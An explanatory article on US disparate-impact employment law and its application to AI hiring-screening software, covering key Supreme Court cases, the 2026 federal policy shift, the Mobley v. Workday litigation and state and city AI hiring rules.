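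Neither requirement mentioned race, but in North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the company required diplomas were still doing the same jobs satisfactorily without them.

In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. It still ruled unanimously against the company, because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded more Black applicants only if it was related to job performance, and Duke Power had never properly studied whether its requirements were. The court did not ban tests or require employers to hire each group in proportion to its numbers.

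Duke Power may not have been as innocent as the lower courts thought. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel points out that the company introduced its written tests on the day Title VII took effect. The office uses that suspicious timing to argue for a narrower reading of *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

### The three steps in the statute

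*Griggs* did not fully settle what each side had to prove. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the disparity. It also eased the employer's burden, requiring only some evidence of a business reason. The workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

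Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of proof back on the employer and wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time. It largely kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
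2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

A practice can be a test, a ranking or, since *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), a manager's judgment. If the applicant shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the 1991 Act lets the court treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could help someone rejected by a system that combines hundreds of facts in ways even its maker can't disentangle.

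An applicant who wins can get back pay and a court order to change the practice. The 1991 Act allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so each person usually recovers less in a disparate-impact case. The case can still be expensive for an employer that rejected thousands of people.

### Testing for a disparity

Suppose software decides who gets a job interview, and it advances 200 of 400 applicants in group A (50%) and 60 of 200 in group B (30%). Under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer can't excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to a balanced final result, so applicants can challenge this stage by itself.

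The four-fifths rule compares the two selection rates. Dividing 30% by 50% gives 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold and so indicates adverse impact, the official term for a disparity of this kind. Group B would have needed 80 interviews instead of 60 to reach the threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to National Law Review, the Guidelines define "selection procedure" broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

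A second test asks whether chance could explain the gap. The software advanced 260 of the 600 applicants, or 43.3%. If group membership made no difference, both groups should have advanced at about that rate, give or take some luck. The standard error measures how much the gap between the groups would typically vary by luck alone:

√(0.433 × 0.567 × (1/400 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

The actual gap is 0.20, or about 4.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a million. Courts often start to take a disparity seriously at two or three standard errors.

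The two tests can disagree, as they do for the smaller and larger employers in this table.

| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 of 40,000 (50%) | 9,600 of 20,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 4.6 |

The employer with 60 applicants fails the four-fifths rule, though its gap could easily be due to chance. The employer with 60,000 passes with a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance. Neither number shows whether a gap of two percentage points is large enough to matter. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a large gap based on a handful of people, and may act on a small one if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

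The result of the four-fifths rule also depends on whether the employer compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98% of group A and 92% of group B pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. But group B's failure rate is 8%, four times group A's 2%.

Neither test identifies the cause of the gap. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence, which everyone in group A has but 80 people in group B lack. In that case, the software advanced 60 of the 120 licensed applicants in group B, or 50%, the same rate as in group A. The licence requirement, not the ranking, caused the disparity. An applicant would have to challenge that requirement and would probably lose.

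Software can pass both tests and still be unfair. For example, it could advance the same share of each group but pick the strongest candidates from group A and choose almost at random from group B. Group B's best applicants would then lose jobs they deserved.

### Proving that the software measures the job

At the second step, the employer normally relies on a validation study, which Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes as a formal analysis showing that a selection process measures qualities relevant to success in the job. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

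- Criterion-related validity means that scores predict or correlate with important parts of how people work. For example, call-centre recruits with higher scores might resolve more complaints.
- Content validity means that the test is a fair sample of the job, like a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a trait, such as attention to detail, that other evidence shows to be important for the job.

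Software that ranks CVs will usually need criterion-related evidence, because a CV is not a sample of the work. An employer could score 300 new recruits, hide the scores from their managers, and compare them with the recruits' job performance a year later. The match is unlikely to be perfect, since even formulas had an average correlation of only .44 with job performance in the research by Kuncel and colleagues.

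This kind of study can go wrong in several ways. If the employer hired only people with high scores, it can't see how those with low scores would have done, which tends to make the software look less accurate than it is. Ratings from prejudiced managers can make biased software look accurate. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study partly because supervisors had ranked workers without a clear standard, so nobody could tell what they had been judging. A vendor's study of shop assistants may also reveal little about warehouse staff, and a study of last year's version of the software may not apply to this year's.

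The employer may have to justify the cut-off as well as the ranking. If everyone who scores above 60 can do the job well, the employer needs a separate reason for a cut-off of 80 that excludes far more of group B.

Even an employer with validated, job-related software can lose at the third step. Suppose the vendor sells another version that costs the same and predicts performance equally well. It would have advanced 182 people from group A (45.5%) and 78 from group B (39%). The total is still 260 interviews, but the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.86. An employer that knows about this version and refuses to use it could be liable.

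### Ricci and the risk of correcting too much

An employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 may want to throw out the results and start again. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of its 2003 firefighter promotion exams and promoted nobody because it feared a disparate-impact suit. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain.

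Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the test sued the city, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that discarding the results because too many of the successful candidates were white was intentional discrimination. The city could have justified doing so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

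Failing the four-fifths rule did not provide that basis, because it establishes only the first step of a plaintiff's case. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative, and the majority found no strong evidence of either.

The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't safely fix the software's results by adding points to everyone in group B. Lowering the cut-off for group B alone would break that rule even if it brought the ratio to exactly 0.8.

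Changing the software before using it is safer. The *Ricci* majority wrote that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity. Suppose a developer tests a ranking tool on old applications and finds that it lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment. The gaps account for much of group B's low scores but do not predict who performs badly. Removing them from the model makes it fairer and no less accurate, and the developer can defend the change without mentioning race.

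A developer can train a model with a penalty for unequal pass rates across racial groups, which narrows the gap without using anyone's race when the model scores real applications. *Ricci* did not settle whether this counts as designing a fair test or as using race to alter the test's results.

Designing a test is also harder to distinguish from changing its results when the test is software, because an employer may use the same tool every week. Throwing out last month's interview list because of its racial balance would look much like what New Haven did. Changing the model for next month's applicants looks more like design, because they have not yet relied on any particular ranking, whereas the New Haven firefighters had spent months studying for an exam they had good reason to think would count.

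### The Trump administration's case against disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He also directed the government to reconsider existing disparate-impact investigations, as Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports. He objected in the order that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, language the Justice Department later quoted.

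The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, accepted the order. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas promised to "fully and robustly comply", according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency has also taken down a 2023 web document that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact.

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not.

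Its lawyers argue that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. They say nearly every hiring procedure has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will be tempted to balance its workforce by race. They reason that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either. They would treat disparate impact as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, so that courts need not strike down the statute. They want three corrections to the EEOC's approach.

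The first would make the employer's defence much easier. Practices such as aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job related, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. In the example with 600 applicants, the employer would probably not need a validation study and could instead explain that the software looks for experience like that of the employer's successful staff.

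The second would require strict proof of causation from the start of a lawsuit. In her first court filing, an applicant would have to identify the ranking as the cause of the disparity and support this with plausible facts. This is the smallest change in principle, because *Wards Cove* already required her to identify a specific practice. But it could stop many cases over hiring software early, since a rejected applicant usually knows only that she was rejected.

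Third, the applicant would have to prove that an alternative practice has less disparate impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. She would lose if the employer's expert could reasonably dispute that the vendor's other version predicts performance as accurately.

The Office also argues that the Guidelines' validation rules are far too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. A small employer might well find it cheaper to drop a useful test, or quietly balance its hiring, than to produce this documentation.

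### The reply from former officials

Former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang and other former officials published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that the Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurring opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

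The former officials' position on the employer's defence is well supported. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and high-school diplomas are job related, yet these are the same kinds of requirement that Duke Power failed to justify. The Office's lawyers can reply that Duke Power's history made intentional discrimination likely. But the Supreme Court decided *Griggs* on the assumption that the company had not intended to discriminate, and Congress later required employers to prove that their practices are job related. A presumption in the employer's favour would undo much of that requirement.

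The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone were enough for liability. Title VII does not go that far, because an employer with a large disparity still wins if its practice is job related and the applicant can't show a suitable alternative. The administration worries that proving a practice is job related costs so much that employers will use racial quotas instead.

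The former officials complain that the Justice Department cites no evidence of how often that happens. Its main example is New Haven, which did discard a test because of race, but the firefighters won their case under Title VII without any narrowing of disparate impact. The Justice Department also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision that similarly narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act. The former officials answer that drawing electoral districts by race has little in common with testing job applicants. The Supreme Court's present majority may disagree, so the ruling is probably the administration's best reason to expect the Court's support.

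The two sides also disagree about what an employer may do when it finds a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this argument could cover a developer who removed employment gaps from a model to help group B. The argument is hard to reconcile with the statute's third step, which penalises employers for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact and which the Office keeps. An employer can hardly consider such alternatives without looking at their effects on each group.

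The former officials argue that AI makes disparate impact more important because the doctrine is "one of the few legal guardrails" that lead employers to check automated decisions. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A rule based on intent would rarely reach this harm, because software has no motive and the employer may have bought it in good faith without knowing whom it would reject.

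### Whom the opinion binds

Executive agencies treat opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, so this one will shape what the EEOC investigates. It does not amend Title VII, override Supreme Court precedent or bind federal courts, as Husch Blackwell explains. Private plaintiffs must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can still sue if the agency dismisses it. Suits over screening software, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, continue.

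The Uniform Guidelines remain formally in force until the EEOC publishes a final rule rescinding them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two plans. The EEOC intended to withdraw its interpretive guidance, including the validation framework, in November 2026, effective January 2027, and had not opened this plan to public comment. It wanted to end the related record-keeping requirements through a slower process with public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

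Federal agencies have meanwhile treated the Guidelines inconsistently. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, then removed the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM still requires federal agencies to use job-related hiring practices based on sound job analysis.

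Rescinding the Guidelines could leave private employers worse off in one respect, because they would still have to prove in court that a challenged practice is job related but would lose the official method for doing so. According to National Law Review, courts may still find the old validation principles persuasive, and employers should not destroy records they might need for their defence. Experts gave similar advice in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026).

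State law gives employers, especially those that hire nationally, another reason to keep testing their software despite the federal retreat from disparate impact. New York and New Jersey expanded their disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and Epstein Becker Green lists Illinois, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Minnesota among the other states where such claims are possible.

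That retreat hurts rejected applicants even though they can still sue. Someone in group B who doesn't get an interview cannot know that the software advanced 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The EEOC can demand those figures from an employer during an investigation, before anyone has sued. A private plaintiff usually gets them only after persuading a judge to let the case proceed, and the Justice Department wants judges to require more facts at that stage.

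## Whether a human final decision protects an employer

A human final decision gives an employer no special defense under Title VII, because the employer is responsible for its recruiters' choices as well as its software's. Employers and software companies still often answer claims of biased screening by saying that the software only recommends and people decide. In practice, a human decision may make it harder for rejected applicants to prove that the software caused their rejection, or to sue together.

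### Balanced hiring does not excuse a biased screen

In the example with 600 applicants, the software advanced 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose interviewers then hire 30 people from group A and 15 from group B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software screening | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Interviews | 30 of 200 (15%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 0.60 |
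| Whole process | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 1.00 |

The employer could argue that its interviewers corrected the software, since both groups ended with the same chance of a job. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Connecticut made that argument to the U.S. Supreme Court about a written test for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of the Black candidates passed the test, compared with 80% of the white candidates. Shortly before the trial, the state promoted about 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates.

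The court ruled 5–4 that this favourable "bottom line" was not a defence. Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black employees did not compensate those whom the test had excluded. The dissenters argued that because plaintiffs use group statistics to prove disparate impact, employers should be able to use them in defence. They also feared that employers would abandon tests or adopt quotas.

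The 140 people in group B whom the software rejected can therefore challenge the screening, even though the interviewers, who never met them, treated the rest of group B well.

The interviews also created a disparity in the other direction, since group A's success rate there is only 60% of group B's. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But if the interviewers favoured group B to balance the totals, group A's applicants could sue for intentional discrimination. A more innocent explanation is that the software set a higher bar for group B, so the people who passed it were stronger. That would help the rejected applicants' case, because it suggests the software turned away good candidates.

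A balanced result still somewhat helps an employer. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies normally don't take action over one stage of a process if the whole process has no adverse impact, though private plaintiffs still can. A court calculating back pay would also have to ask how many of the 140 would have been hired after an interview.

*Teal* concerned a test that candidates had to pass, whereas many employers use software that only ranks applicants. If recruiters open all 600 files and treat the score as one fact among several, a rejected applicant will find it harder to show that the score changed the outcome. But if they stop reading after the first 260, the ranking works much like Connecticut's test.

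### Human judgment is open to the same claim

An employer might try to avoid the problem by not letting any stage depend on a fixed score. Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, lost four promotions to white applicants. The bank had no precise, formal criteria and relied on the judgment of white supervisors who knew the candidates and the jobs, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988).

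Until then, the court had applied disparate-impact analysis only to objective practices (Allred, 1988, *Disparate Impact Analysis and Subjective Employment Practices*). The justices extended it to subjective ones. Justice O'Connor pointed out that Duke Power could otherwise have kept its diploma requirement and aptitude tests, added a brief interview, and called the whole system subjective. An employer could then have given a test almost any weight, as long as the test did not formally decide the outcome.

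Her reasoning applies directly to a recruiter who approves a software ranking, because adding a person does not take the ranking outside Title VII.

*Watson* did not make such challenges easy. O'Connor and three other justices worried that employers, unable to validate a supervisor's judgment as they can a typing test, might adopt quotas to avoid liability. They also favoured requiring plaintiffs to identify a specific practice, a rule the court adopted a year later in *Wards Cove*. Identifying one is difficult when a manager simply preferred someone else.

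### Biased advice to an independent decision-maker

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court considered an employer whose final decision-maker had no prejudice of her own. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. Two supervisors resented his military duties, and one of them accused him of breaking a workplace rule. The hospital's head of human resources relied on the accusation, reviewed his personnel file and fired him.

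The hospital argued that the person who fired Staub had made up her own mind. The court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to get the employee fired or otherwise penalised, and the act is a sufficiently direct, or "proximate", cause of that outcome. A second person's independent judgment does not automatically break the causal link. Staub sued under a law that protects members of the armed forces, but the court called that law very similar to Title VII.

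Suppose a hiring manager sets a screening tool to mark down graduates of historically Black colleges, and a recruiter who knows nothing about the setting rejects the low scorers. *Staub* suggests that the recruiter's good faith would not protect the employer. The employer might escape liability if she investigated and rejected someone for a reason unrelated to the setting, such as a missing nursing licence. Reading the file is not enough if she still takes the score into account.

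*Staub* is less useful when nobody meant to discriminate, because its test depends on a supervisor's motive. An applicant harmed by software that picked up a bias from past hiring would normally need a disparate-impact claim.

### Scattered decisions are harder to attack together

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) gives employers a stronger reason to leave decisions to people. About 1.5 million women wanted to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, which the company largely left to local managers. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs in its stores but only a third of the management jobs.

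The Supreme Court refused by 5–4 to let the women proceed as a class. A class action needs a common question whose answer helps to resolve every member's claim. The majority thought there was no such question because thousands of managers had made separate decisions at their own discretion. It accepted that discretion can cause a disparate impact, as *Watson* had held, but each woman would have to show that her own manager's use of it had harmed her. A biased test given to every applicant would have been different, because all of them could have challenged it.

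Leaving the final decision to individual managers can make a disparity harder to challenge. Suppose a company has 100 managers and each considers 60 applicants. Every manager advances 20 of 40 people from group A and 6 of 20 from group B, so group B's selection rate is 60% of group A's. The gap for any one manager is only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance, but the gap across the company is almost 15 standard errors, which is too large for chance to explain. Even so, a court may not let the applicants combine their claims unless some common practice links the managers.

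Now suppose the company replaces the managers with software that advances 50% of group A and 45% of group B. The ratio rises to 0.9, and 300 more people from group B get interviews. But the gap is still about 3.7 standard errors, and it comes from one practice that the company has recorded. The rejected applicants can now bring a group lawsuit much more easily, although the company treats them more fairly.

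A lawyer concerned only with class actions might therefore advise the company to keep managers making the final decision. That could make hiring less fair and also lose the company good workers, since Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overruled a hiring test chose people who left sooner.

The advantage of leaving decisions to managers' discretion has limits. In 2012 a federal appeals court allowed Black brokers at Merrill Lynch to sue as a class because company-wide rules on forming teams and distributing accounts had shaped local managers' choices. Software also gives an employer a better chance of justifying its decisions, because the employer can test whether scores predict performance, which it can rarely do when many managers each apply their own unwritten standards.

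The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could once have filled some of the gap, because it can sue for a group without meeting the class-action rules. In September 2025, however, the agency told staff to close all disparate-impact investigations, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued to reopen hers. In November 2025, a judge held that she had no standing to challenge the agency's decision and suggested that she sue Amazon directly. The agency's retreat makes private group lawsuits more important, and the largest one over hiring software is against Workday.

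### Mobley v. Workday: the software company as an agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used screening software from Workday, a human resources software firm, and that every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a role whose requirements, he says, mirrored those of the contract job he already had there.

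Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In the amended complaint, he argued that Workday was liable as an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an indirect employer. The EEOC, which then still supported disparate-impact claims over software, backed him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

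Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. She held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it. She wrote that distinguishing between the two would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

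Lin did not hold that every software vendor is an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools went further by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin dismissed the employment-agency theory because Workday did not find candidates for employers, and she did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

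Lin's main worry was a gap in responsibility. At the hearing, she described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer that knew nothing about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for it.

The recruiter who uses the software is also unlikely to be the defendant. Lin noted that the federal appeals court for the western states does not hold individual supervisors liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. Delegating the task to Workday does not remove the employer's own liability.

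The ruling let Mobley's disparate-impact claims continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted to discriminate. At this stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but the automation could be a simple rule that the employer set, which would resemble the spreadsheet. The plaintiffs will also need data on other applicants to show whether race, age, disability or something else explains Mobley's rejections.

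### The age claim and the "unified policy"

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward for a much larger group. Title VII does not cover age. Mobley brought this claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. People must choose to join a group lawsuit under the ADEA, known as a "collective", whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who does not opt out.

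Workday based its objection on the role of the human decision-maker. It said that its tools do not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. It also said that employers could turn off or ignore the AI features, so no single policy applied to everyone.

Lin rejected both points in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and gives the employer a label for the match, including "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Even if Workday was right that its software couldn't reject anyone without the employer's participation, a "low" label could count as a refusal to recommend. Mobley's theory was that the software took part in the decision, which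 is a broader claim than that it made the decision.

Lin found the "unified policy" in Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Employers may give the results different weight, and the effect may vary by employer, but whether the system disadvantages older applicants overall is a question common to all those applicants. She quoted the passage from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* about a biased test given to every applicant. Recruiters' freedom to disagree with the scores did not turn them into thousands of unrelated decisions.

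To belong to the collective, a person aged 40 or over must have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Applicants seeking a court order to change the software do not have to show that they were qualified or would have got the job. They need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. A person's qualifications may matter if they seek damages.

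Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Law and the Workplace (2025) suggested that the collective could be one of the largest ever certified. The conditions for membership will make it smaller than those figures imply. The case had "thousands" of plaintiffs by April 2026, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

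The certification supports the plaintiffs less than the size of the collective suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that courts grant this first step almost routinely. Lin did not apply the stricter class-action test from *Dukes*. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can ask her to break up the collective and could argue that its system merely carries out each employer's preferences.

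In late July 2025 Lin also refused to exclude people employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that Workday wanted to exclude them partly because it had bought HiredScore after Mobley sued.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had held the same. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that she found persuasive the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered, though courts no longer have to defer to agencies.

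The same order dismissed claims under California law and one plaintiff's claim of physical disability discrimination, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend both. Lin accepted the amended claims on 22 June. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, so state law could apply to what it did there even if the applicant and the job were elsewhere. Lin also held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, without proof that any particular customer had broken the law.

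The amended disability claim alleges that software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment, and lower applicants' scores because of them. Nobody has to enter a diagnosis for that to happen. A recruiter who sees only a "low" label could not tell that cancer treatment had contributed to it.

Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She did not decide whether it had merit. The claims rest on different laws and had reached different stages by July 2026.

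| Alleged ground | Federal law | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Title VII | Mobley's disparate-impact claim continues, with no certified class |
| Sex | Title VII | Added by new plaintiffs, with no certified class |
| Age, 40 and over | ADEA | Preliminary nationwide collective |
| Disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Claims continue, with no certified class |

Employers also have an easier defence to age claims. They only have to prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, while Title VII requires them to prove business necessity. A screening tool could therefore have the same effect on Black applicants and older applicants but violate only Title VII.

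A ruling on evidence may matter as much as any of these. On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias testing. Maatman and colleagues explain that attorney–client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Beeler also found that Workday did not have the control over its customers' applicant data that the rules require, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

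Software may therefore leave a better record than a hundred managers would, but applicants may not get to see it. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check that statement against the test results, which are protected from disclosure. They did win access to Workday's reports to the government about the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools.

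A judge said in January 2026 that evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Before certifying a class, courts consider whether its lawyers can represent it adequately.

On 6 July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end. By then, no court had decided whether Workday's software has a disparate impact on anyone or whether Workday is liable.

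### What "we do not make hiring decisions" can still achieve

Workday continues to deny the allegations. It told Reuters that its recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and look only at job qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). It has also described its products as having "a focus on human decision-making".

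This answer failed to end the case early, but it could succeed later on the facts. If Workday's records showed that recruiters opened every application and interviewed people labelled "low" almost as often as those labelled "strong", the labels could hardly have caused many rejections. The answer would be very weak if recruiters almost never opened the "low" files.

Real human judgment would help Workday more than it would help the employers that use its software. If employers made their own decisions and used the software much like a spreadsheet, Workday might not be their agent. The employers would still be liable for any unjustified disparity, whether it came from the labels or from their recruiters, so they can't assume that a defence designed for Workday will also protect them.

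### State and city rules

Some state and city rules depend on how much a person contributes to the decision, while others apply regardless.

| Place | Rule | Effect of a human final decision |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144, on bias audits | Can take a tool outside the law if its output carries little enough weight |
| California | Civil rights regulations | No exemption |
| California | Privacy regulations | Exempts an employer if the human involvement is real |
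| Illinois | Human Rights Act, on discriminatory AI | No exemption |
| Illinois | Video interview law | Removes a duty to report applicants' race and ethnicity |
| Colorado | 2024 AI act | No exemption if the tool is a substantial factor |

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a result showing that one group is selected at half the rate of another and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under Title VII could use that result as evidence.

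The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and not the one with the most weight, can therefore decide that it needs no audit.

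Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and 13 required notices to applicants. That does not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside it. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking the law.

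New York's state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

#### California

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover a computer process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", so having a recruiter confirm the result does not exempt an employer. The regulations require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to an employer's defence. An employer that wants credit for its tests would probably have to disclose them, so it can't easily use this defence and keep the secrecy that Workday won.

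By contrast, human involvement can exempt a business from some duties under the state's privacy regulations. From January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for hiring and other significant decisions must explain it to applicants and, with some exceptions, let them opt out, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid these duties, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

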